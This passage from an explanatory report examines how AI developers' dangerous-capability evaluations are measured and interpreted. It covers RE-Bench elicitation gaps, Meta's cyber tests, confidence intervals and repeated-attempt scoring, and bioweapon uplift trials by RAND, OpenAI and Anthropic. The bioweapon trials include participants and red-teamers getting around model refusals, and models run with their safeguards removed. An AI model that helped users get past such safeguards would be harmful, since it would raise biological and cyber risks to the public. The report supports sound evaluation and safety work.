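None of this gives an error rate for developers' private tests of dangerous capabilities. Those tests may have fewer errors than public benchmarks because specialists write many of them, or more errors because fewer outsiders can check them.

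### Anthropic, METR and RE-Bench

Comparing a score with an independent run can reveal faults that nobody noticed in the transcripts. RE-Bench is a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on modified versions of four of them and reported an average score of 0.2386. A score of 0 matches the starting solution given to the model, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution.

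Anthropic had obtained 0.21 from the previous model, widely known as Sonnet 3.6, and described the change between models as "within the noise". But METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same four tasks, according to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30, far more than the 0.03 difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

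The post's author takes this as a sign that Anthropic's elicitation was weak. Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure, which it hoped to reduce. The author accepts that there may have been a good reason for the gap but argues that Anthropic should have explained it.

Weak elicitation is a plausible explanation, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it. Anthropic had modified the tasks, and the two groups may also have used different computers, time limits or rules for combining attempts. To find the cause, someone would have to run Sonnet 3.6 in both set-ups and change one factor at a time.

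If the question was how well Sonnet 3.7 could do at its best, this looks like a measurement failure, because a score of 0.24 is hard to trust when another tester got twice that score with an older model. The case for an interpretation failure is weaker, because Anthropic warned readers about the comparison and did not claim a clear improvement between its models. It did describe Sonnet 3.7's score as well below human performance. METR's 0.51 is also well below 1, but it doesn't show what Sonnet 3.7 would have scored in METR's set-up. The system card would have been more useful if it had included METR's figure and discussed the gap.

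Anthropic's wider verdict, that Sonnet 3.7 could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher, also rested on three sets of tests besides RE-Bench. The model solved an average of 9.65 of 42 hard software-repair tasks, or 23%, against a threshold of 50%. A moderate fault would not have closed that gap. On another test, which involved removing near-duplicate entries from a file, the model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, against a threshold of 20%, or 6 trials. Anthropic acknowledged that this was close, and even a small weakness in the set-up could have kept the model below the threshold.

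RE-Bench no longer provides much reassurance about the strongest models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page of later results from METR's logs, lists a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6. That rate is based only on passes and failures, so it cannot be compared with the figures of 0.24 or 0.51.

### Meta and Project Zero

The dispute over Meta's cybersecurity tests is easier to settle, because a second team reran the tests with a better set-up. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), by Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, introduced tests of whether language models could find and exploit certain programming errors. According to SC Magazine's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*, no model came close to passing. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models had some way to go before they did well on this benchmark, and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and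 defence in their present state.

About two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reported results from a framework that let models work more like human security researchers. One model's score on a set of tests rose from 5% to 100%, mostly because the framework gave it tools and room to reason step by step, and partly because it was allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart use this result as their example of elicitation.

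Meta's conclusion involved both a measurement failure and an interpretation failure. The low scores could not show what the models would do with ordinary tools. The researchers knew which tools they had provided, so they could have limited their conclusion to that set-up. Their claim that models were far from doing well on the benchmark proved wrong for a model that already existed.

Their other conclusion may still have been true. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accepts that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities but calls Meta's reasoning "totally wrong". Concluding from the score of 100% that the model was dangerous would have been just as bad, because the tests covered only basic skills.

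### How much elicitation is enough

Developers can reply that perfect elicitation is impossible. Nobody can try every prompt and tool, so a critic can always say that more effort would have changed a low score. Testing also costs money. Kapoor and colleagues skipped one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, and they ran most of their evaluations only once. Zhu and colleagues accept that avoiding every flaw in a benchmark is sometimes infeasible. Even the forum post, which is very critical of developers, concedes that better elicitation costs more than a better explanation of existing results.

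This is a good reason to stop testing at some point, but it doesn't make the last score proof that the model lacks an ability. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to disclose the flaws they cannot remove and estimate how much these affect the results. A company could likewise report what elicitation it tried, how much each improvement raised the score, and how far the final score was from the threshold.

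How much effort testers should put into elicitation depends on how close the score is to the threshold. If a model is just below it, as Sonnet 3.7 was on the test with near-duplicate entries, another round of elicitation is especially useful. A wide margin is reassuring only once the testers have tried good tools and several attempts, since the change in Meta's tests was large enough to overturn almost any margin. When several serious improvements in a row barely change the score, testers can reasonably stop, though a better method may turn up later.

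Testers can also give a model more help than the evaluation question allows. Anthropic gave Sonnet 3.7 specialised software that handled the low-level steps of an attack, and the model then achieved every objective in two of three large practice networks. Anthropic did not treat this as a sign of immediate harm, because the software did not yet work outside those scenarios. The result would be more worrying if real attackers could build a version that worked elsewhere.

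## Reading the numbers: samples, uncertainty and scoring rules

A test can run correctly and still lead to a false statement about the model. Someone has to turn the passes and failures into a number and then state what the number means, and either step can introduce an error. Most of these errors are interpretation failures, but the calculation can also reveal a measurement failure, usually that the test has too few tasks to answer the question.

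### The margin around a score

A score describes the tasks in the test, but developers usually want to know how the model would do on similar tasks in general. If the tasks are a fair draw from that wider population, and the result on one does not affect the result on another, the standard error shows how much the score would typically vary from one draw to the next:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of the model's pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks it passed and n is the number of tasks. In the invented example, the model broke into 12 of 40 practice networks, or 30%, so the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7.2 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from 16% to 44%. If the developer repeated the exercise many times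 with new networks, about 95% of the intervals should contain the model's true success rate.

In small tests, fewer of them do. The figure of 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which describes averages well only when n is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results for which they knew the true success rates. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, or every question wrong, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for 95% confidence uses z = 1.96 in this formula:

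( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The range of 18% to 45% given earlier for the practice networks is a Wilson interval, which is almost the same as Miller's. The choice between them matters more near 0% and 100%, where many safety questions are decided. According to Google's June 2025 technical report *Gemini 2.5*, the Gemini 2.5 Pro model solved 1 of 13 hard hacking challenges. If those 13 are a fair sample of similar challenges, the simple formula gives a range from −7% to 22%, even though a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 1% to 33%. Bowyer and colleagues do not object to the simple formula for tests with thousands of questions.

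### No failures in 20 trials

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard against 20 attacks drawn at random from a large collection, and the safeguard stops them all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. The developer can therefore rule out failure rates above 14% with 95% confidence (one-sided, because only the upper limit matters). The developer cannot rule out a rate of 10%, because a safeguard with that rate would still stop all 20 attacks about one time in eight.

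If a safeguard stops all 20 attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Reporting both facts would be sound, but claiming that "the safeguard stops these attacks" would be an interpretation failure. If the decision required a failure rate below 1%, the test would also be a measurement failure, because the developer would need 299 trials without a failure to show that.

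The same calculation applies when a model never succeeds at something dangerous. Google ran 11 tests of situational awareness, which measured whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could work out and use details of its own setting. The model failed all 50 trials on each of 8 tests. If the trials were independent, a success rate of almost 6% per trial remains possible on each of those 8 tests. That is low for a single use, but a deployed model may get thousands of chances. Google also read the failed attempts and reported that the model often failed to find a credible strategy, which is some evidence that the true rates were lower.

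### Related questions and repeated runs

Test writers often produce tasks in groups, such as ten questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong, so the ten results carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

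Here, s_ic is the score on question i in group c, s_jc is the score on a different question in the same group, and s̄ is the average over all n questions. The sum is large when scores within a group tend to be high or low together, and close to zero when they are unrelated. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. The clustered error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and nearly twice the simple one on a set of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages.

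Suppose the 40 practice networks turn out to be 10 designs in four versions each, and the model broke into every version of three designs and no version of the other seven. The score is still 12 out of 40, but the developer has only ten independent results. The standard error doubles to 14.5 points, and a Wilson interval for 3 out of 10 runs from 11% to 60%. The new interval includes the team's threshold of 50%, which was above the old interval of 18% to 45%. If an analyst had the list of designs and still published the old interval, that would be an interpretation failure. There may also be a measurement failure, since ten designs are probably too few to settle the question.

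The clustered formula is unreliable with so few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Commissioning more designs is better than commissioning more versions of each design. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies similar thinking to planning a test from earlier results.

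Running the same questions again also helps less than one might expect. Miller splits the variance of an average score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

Var(average) = ( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

Here x is the model's expected score on a question, so Var(x) reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. E[σ²] is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question. Raising K reduces only the variance that comes from repeated answers. In Miller's example, where expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, going from one answer per question to two cuts the total variance by a third, and unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds.

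Analysts have to decide whether their claim is about the questions in the test or about all questions of that kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call accuracy on the first benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the second generalised accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST. Generalised accuracy needs a wider uncertainty interval. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work, includes a comparison on a set of hard science questions. Some pairs of models could differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the wider population. An analyst who uses the wider interval for a claim about the fixed set may dismiss a real difference, and one who uses the narrower interval for a claim about the wider population may report a difference that does not exist.

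Evaluators don't always state whether a published margin of error covers variation between runs on the same questions or the uncertainty from testing only a sample of possible questions. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on a test of practical virology, over at least ten runs. With one answer per question, a test would need about 28,000 questions to get a standard error of 0.3 points for the wider population of questions. The margin therefore probably describes variation between runs, and a reader who applied it to virology questions in general would be much too confident.

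### Comparing two models

Developers often argue that a new model is about as capable as an older one that they have already judged safe. Suppose the old model passes 40 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 50 of another 100, drawn independently. The standard error of the difference combines the errors of the two scores:

SE_difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ) = √( 0.0024 + 0.0025 ) = 0.07

The difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 24 points. This result doesn't establish whether the new model is more capable, because the data are compatible with both a small decline and a rise of more than 20 points. A developer who is reassured by a difference "within the noise" wrongly concludes that the new model is no more capable.

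If both models attempted the same tasks, the analyst can do better by comparing them task by task. Some tasks are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out:

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the tasks. Suppose the new model passed 35 of the 40 tasks that the old one passed, plus 15 others. Then r is about 0.6, the standard error falls to 4.4 points, and the interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. The totals are still 40 and 50, but the results are now evidence that the new model is better. A developer that had the task-by-task results but reported no clear difference would have made an interpretation failure that understates a rise in capability. Outsiders who see only the totals cannot make this calculation, and Miller urges developers to publish the paired differences.

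Counting wins across tests can mislead in a similar way. In Miller's invented example, the model Dreadnought beats the model Galleon on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the third by 2.5 points. But the third test has 5,000 questions, and Galleon's lead on it is the only difference whose interval excludes zero.

Testers can estimate in advance how many tasks they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, the number is roughly:

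n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the two models' scores. In the paired example V is 0.19, so detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 150 tasks. With separate samples V is 0.49, and each model needs about 385. Smaller differences need far larger tests. Miller calculates that detecting 3 points takes about 969 questions, having taken V as 1/9. The assumptions stated in the paper actually give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727. Both numbers are far above the 48 challenges in one of Google's main cybersecurity tests. (Trials with people need the same planning, and each participant costs much more than a question.)

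### One attempt or many

If a model has a chance p of succeeding on one attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed on this basis because it expected that a model able to pass 10% of the time could easily be improved. The rule suits a hacker who can keep trying and see when an attack has worked. It makes no sense for a yes-or-no question, where five random guesses include the right answer 97% of the time.

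The formula works for a single task but can give badly wrong results when applied to an average over many. Suppose a model passes 30% of tasks on the first attempt. If it has a 30% chance on every task, five attempts would raise its score to 83%. If it always passes the same 30% of tasks and never passes the rest, its score would still be 30%. NIST describes a case in which the average did not show such a difference. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. They answered each question fairly consistently on the task about simple tables, but their answers to the same question varied more on the task about logical fallacies.

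Comparisons also fail when models get different numbers of attempts. In the cybersecurity test with 48 challenges, Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, and the other models had 10 to 30. A model with a 2% chance per attempt would solve a challenge 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 64% of the time with 50. Some of the reported improvement over earlier models may therefore come from the extra attempts, which would overstate the growth in dangerous capability. Google disclosed the numbers of attempts, so readers could notice this, but correcting for it requires the success rate on each challenge.

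Developers sometimes need to know how likely a model is to succeed on every attempt. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k, so a model that is right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 35% of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to cover this kind of reliability as well as accuracy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns evaluators that they change what they measure when they switch between averaging over attempts and counting a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

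### Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research, rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 because the scoring rule changed. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists 0.73 and states that Google recalculated the result with METR's method. That version no longer includes the lower score, so the 0.15 figure relies on *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*.

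Neither number is a probability of success. Each task produces a measurement, such as how fast a program runs, and the testers convert it to a common scale:

normalised score = (y − y_s) / (y_r − y_s)

Here y is the model's result, y_s is the result of a poor starting solution given to the model, and y_r is the result of a reference solution by the task's author. A score of 0.15 means that the model covered 15% of the distance from the starting result to the reference result, and a model that beats the reference solution scores above 1. Because this score is not a probability of success, it can't be used in the formula for repeated attempts, which would give a meaningless 99.9% for a score of 0.15 and k = 43.

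The number 43 comes from the method Google described in June. METR's procedure allows the model a total of 32 hours per task, which testers can divide into 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. For the shorter runs, Google ran each task 64 times, repeatedly drew 43 of those runs at random, and kept the highest score from each draw. On one task the model could not see its own score, so there was no way to tell which run to keep, and Google used the average score instead.

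The lower number shows roughly how far the model gets in a typical run, which matters to someone who will run it once and use the result. A laboratory with spare computers could instead run the model many times and use an automatic score to pick the best run, and the higher number shows how far that run gets. If Google wanted to know how much the model could contribute to AI research with reasonable effort, 0.15 was too low. Google describes the change as a recalculation, so the fault seems to have been an interpretation failure that could be corrected without new data.

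Google corrected the number in the model card but left much of the surrounding argument unchanged. It still put the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance and cited its "poor median performance" as a reason to think it could not greatly speed up research. Reporting a median is legitimate, but Google did not explain how a score of 0.73 and a level of 10–30% could both be true. In June it reported that the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, and beat them on two tasks. It kept its verdict, this time on the grounds that its alert threshold was above human level. The threshold was that high because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge, which makes them unusually easy for AI. The report does not give a number for the threshold.

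A headline saying that Gemini could do 73% of a researcher's job would have overstated its ability. Google used only five of the seven tasks, all far shorter than a research project, and the 73% is a position on a scale that runs from one program's score to another's.

### Choices that an interval leaves out

No ordinary confidence interval around 0.15 would have included 0.73, because analysts calculate the interval after choosing the scoring rule. The usual formulas cover chance variation, given one set of tasks, one set-up and one scoring rule. They don't account for other choices the analyst could reasonably have made.

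Suppose 6 of the 28 failed runs in the network test were software crashes. If the analyst counts them as failures, the score is 12 out of 40, or 30%. If the analyst drops them, it is 12 out of 34, or 35%. Either choice may be defensible, but the interval around each score doesn't include the uncertainty about which choice is right. It also doesn't account for grading errors, which would remain even if the developer added many more tasks.

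Some choices make a result look more precise without making it more accurate. Testers can lower a model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, so that repeated runs agree. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model averages 67% at normal temperature but 75% at zero, where it always gives its most likely answer, so the testers are no longer measuring the same quantity.

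Picking the best of many results tends to overstate the true success rate. Suppose an engineer tries ten prompts, each on a separate set of 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The best of the ten scores about 58% on average, and about one time in four its 95% interval lies entirely above 50%. The worst scores about 42% on average, so a developer that tested ten checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) and reported only the least alarming result would understate the danger by as much.

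The usual remedy is to test the chosen prompt again on fresh tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to tune their set-up on one group of tasks and report results from another. It calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests reserving 20–30% of the tasks for the final score and not looking at them during tuning. The developer with 40 practice networks would then have only 8 to 12 for the final score, which would make the interval very wide. Evaluators with few tasks often have to choose between a biased score and an imprecise one, and the Network accepts that the right split depends on how many tasks there are.

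Testers sometimes have good reason to report a maximum. METR's method for RE-Bench takes the best run because it is meant to measure what a user could get from a fixed amount of computer time. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability may also report the highest score from all its checkpoints as a cautious estimate. In both cases, readers need to know how many runs the testers chose from. The network's guidance is for evaluators to record the settings they discarded, which would let an auditor find that number.

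### How researchers report uncertainty

When Miller wrote in 2024, machine-learning researchers usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception because it gave confidence intervals. Miller thought these intervals were probably too narrow for reading tests, where Meta had ignored the grouping of questions, and too wide for some tests with partial credit.

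With a team of 29 expert reviewers, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 papers for *Measuring what Matters*, all of which introduced tests for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers coding the same paper sometimes disagreed, so the true share could be somewhat different, but it could be a majority only if a great many papers were miscoded.

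Error bars would not have fixed all of these papers, because the formulas depend on randomly sampled tasks. Bean and colleagues found that only 7.0% of the papers relied entirely on random sampling, while 12.3% took all their tasks from readily available datasets. When tasks are chosen for convenience, a narrow interval shows how well the model does on more tasks from the same source, but not whether it would do as well on the tasks that matter, which is a question of validity.

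The survey covers academic papers, so it does not show how often developers omit margins from their safety reports. It also ends before most official guidance appeared. In its July 2026 guidance, the network asks evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent, and to choose the number of tasks with a calculation like the one above. NIST's voluntary draft of January 2026 includes a section on analysing and reporting results. Software has also become easier to find. Bowyer and colleagues published a small library for Bayesian intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a tool for small tests graded by AI models.

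## Reading studies of human uplift

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group ordinary tools such as web search, then measure how much better the first group does. Most of these trials are about biology because developers worry that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. A model's high score on biology questions does not show that it could help a beginner, who may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

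Trials with people are slow and expensive, so there are few of them and most are small. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies and listed one trial, by Anthropic, though it left out an older OpenAI study. Small samples make it easy to read too much into a result, whether or not it shows uplift.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about and randomly assign them to work with or without the AI model, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time. Graders score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the researchers compare the groups' scores.

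The measured uplift depends on the comparison tools as much as on the model. If the comparison group uses web search, the trial measures what AI adds to web search, but search engines now include AI summaries. Unless researchers block these summaries, the comparison group gets some AI help and the trial understates the uplift.

The choice of outcome also limits what a trial can show. Most trials grade written plans or answers, because laboratory work costs far more. Batalis gives a parallel from medicine, where a drug may kill cancer cells in a dish but fail in an animal because it never reaches the tumour. Similarly, a good written plan may fail when someone who has never worked in a laboratory tries to carry it out.

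Researchers can express the result in two ways:

absolute uplift = p_AI − p_control

relative uplift = p_AI / p_control

Here p_AI is the success rate or average score of the group with AI, and p_control is that of the comparison group. The two measures can rank the same results differently:

| Comparison group | AI group | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5× |
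| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2× |
| 60% | 90% | 30 points | 1.5× |

If 1,000 people attempted the task, AI would add 40 successes in the top row and 300 in the bottom row, although the ratio in the top row is much higher. Anyone estimating how many people could cause harm needs the absolute figure. The ratio is also limited because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If the comparison group succeeds 60% of the time, the highest possible relative uplift is 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

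### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

Most trials end with a significance test, which produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI access had no effect. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. A higher p-value means chance could plausibly explain the difference. It does not show that AI access has no effect, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

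A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. For two groups with true success rates p₁ and p₂, it is roughly:

power ≈ Φ( (p₂ − p₁)/SE − 1.96 )

Here SE is the standard error of the difference, which combines the errors of the two groups in the same way as for two models, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10% and each group has 75 people. The standard error is then 4.3 percentage points, so the rise of 5 points is only 1.17 standard errors, and the trial would detect it with probability Φ(1.17 − 1.96), or about 21%. The chance is this low because the researchers would be comparing about four successes with seven or eight. They would need about 430 people per group to detect the doubling 80% of the time.

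Low power can also exaggerate effects. In a trial of this size, a difference usually has to reach about 8 points to count as significant. If the true rise is 5 points, the one trial in five that detects it will therefore usually overstate it. A reader who sees only the significant trials would overestimate how dangerous AI is.

When a study is used to rule out a worrying uplift, the most useful number is the upper end of the confidence interval, which is the largest uplift consistent with the data. Researchers can decide in advance what size of uplift would be worrying and check whether the upper end falls below that size. If it doesn't, the study can't rule out a worrying uplift, whatever the p-value.

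### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early experiment for the research organisation RAND. Twelve teams of three people played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model from summer 2023. The teams worked for up to seven weeks, and eight experts scored their written plans on a scale from 1 to 9.

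Plans from teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for teams without one, a difference of −0.22 points (p = 0.64). A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about −1.2 to +0.8, so the models might have made the plans clearly worse or somewhat better. With so few teams, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was very large, roughly 1.4 points or more.

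Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not assist with planning a biological attack. The scores support the narrower claim that none of the twelve teams produced a satisfactory plan, but they do not show that the models gave no help. The researchers note that the participants' lack of expertise or the study's design could have hidden a real effect.

The models' safeguards are another reason to keep the conclusion narrow. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. A commenter on the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* pointed out that the results apply to models that users first have to trick into answering, and are weaker evidence about models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

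The public versions of the conclusion were stronger. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that RAND's announcement said language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, although the study had tested only planning. The forum post's title described a difference too small to detect as "no effect". Both are interpretation failures. If the question was whether the models gave any useful help, the study also had a measurement failure, because twelve teams were too few to answer it.

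The same report contains a result that someone could use to overstate the danger. RAND added a team of people skilled at getting around safeguards, and its plan received the highest score, 5.24. But only four experts scored that plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the logs, the team seemed to owe its biology score mostly to careful reading of academic papers. One team's score is very weak evidence about what skilled users gain from a model.

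RAND later published a very different view. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, December 2025) argued that flawed assessments might be creating a false sense of security. It relied on historical cases rather than a new trial and discussed newer models, so the two publications can both be right.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reported a larger experiment, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each person answered five research questions. Graders scored the answers without knowing which tools each person had used.

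Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a scale of 1 to 10, by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and OpenAI's text gives no confidence intervals for them. OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift" and added that the gain was too small to be conclusive.

OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction started an argument. Someone who runs 20 tests with no real effects will on average get one result below the 0.05 significance threshold by chance. The correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five questions in two groups of people. If it counted all 50 combinations, each p-value had to be below 0.001 to be significant. With 25 people on each side, a single comparison would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect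 only if that effect was more than one standard deviation, which is very large.

According to a footnote in OpenAI's report, the difference would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy. Walsh calls this the core objection to the study. The critics have a good case if total accuracy was the main question from the start, because a single planned test needs no correction. But some correction was necessary if the researchers would have been equally ready to report any of the 50 results. Researchers can avoid this dispute by naming one main outcome before they collect data.

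The deeper problem, which OpenAI itself pointed out, is that standard corrections protect against false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm. OpenAI wrote in the discussion section that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, which is a fair reading of the data. The phrase "at most" is harder to defend because it sets an upper limit on the uplift, and the report acknowledges that the study could detect only very large effects.

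Other people then made the result sound even more reassuring. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, and the newsletter article *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search* reported a "negligible additional risk". But average scores had risen in both groups. A better headline would have been that GPT-4 might have helped experts a little and that the study was too small to be sure.

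The study also cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model's refusals, so the averages do not show that experts gain more from AI than students do. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

### Anthropic's trial for Claude 4

Anthropic ran its trial before it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The system card does not mention random assignment or blind grading.

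Anthropic had set two limits in advance. Uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. The table converts both limits into the scores they would require:

| Group or limit | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |
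| Highest "acceptable" uplift | 70% | 2.8 |
| A perfect score | 100% | 4 |
| "Significant additional risk" | 125% | 5 |

The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* calls the thresholds in this trial "absurd". The arithmetic supports that complaint for the upper threshold of 5×. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×. An uplift of 5× was possible only if that group scored 20% or less.

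Anthropic gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, this limit was also out of reach, because the group with Claude would have needed to score 105%. If it means an average score of 80%, a strong model could reach it.

The lower limit could be reached, and Opus 4 came close, scoring 2.53× against a limit of 2.8×. A literal reading of the limit would have cleared the model, but Anthropic said the result was too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards and released Opus 4 with them. The faulty upper limit therefore did not make this decision less cautious. It could have made a decision about a later model less cautious if staff had waited for a 5× result before treating the risk as significant.

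In the system card, Anthropic partly defends the limits by saying that they came from its analysis of the threat and that it used similar ones here to be conservative, even though written plans are a weak stand-in for the real world. A fivefold rise makes sense for the chance that an attack succeeds, which starts very low, but much less sense for marks on a plan, where a beginner can earn 25% for getting some of the steps right. High marks also don't show that a plan would work. Every participant's plan in this trial contained critical failures, including those that scored well. Claiming that Opus 4 made people 2.5 times as likely to build a weapon would therefore have badly overstated the result.

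Anthropic's later post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) discusses the trial but not the complaint about its thresholds.

The groups were also small, so the uplift estimates are imprecise, which matters more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4. Anthropic gave the scores as 25% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 63% ± 13% without saying what the ± means. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.7× to 3.6×, which includes the 2.8× limit. The interval for Sonnet 4 then stays below 2.5×, which supports Anthropic's claim that the model was under the limit. If the ± figures are the half-widths of 95% intervals, Sonnet 4's uplift could be as high as 3×, and the trial alone could not rule out an uplift over the limit. Anthropic also noted that it had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that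 was probably less capable. It had other evidence for its conclusion about Sonnet 4, including a review by outside experts.

In its later post, Anthropic contrasted its result with RAND's and took the difference as a sign that models had become more dangerous. Models had certainly improved, but some of the difference could come from how the studies were run. Only Anthropic had removed its model's safeguards, and the two studies used different tasks and graders.

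Anthropic is more careful in the post about a 2024 laboratory pilot, in which eight people did basic tasks with or without Claude. It saw no evidence of uplift, but noted that both groups had done surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. It concluded that the study was too small to be strong evidence either way, and then helped fund a larger one.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

That larger study is the strongest public evidence so far on whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either web search only or web search plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resembled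 the steps for making a virus.

The design avoided several problems of the earlier trials. The researchers named their main outcome, completing three central tasks, in advance. They blocked AI tools, including summaries in search results, for the comparison group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the study, but before they knew who was in which group.

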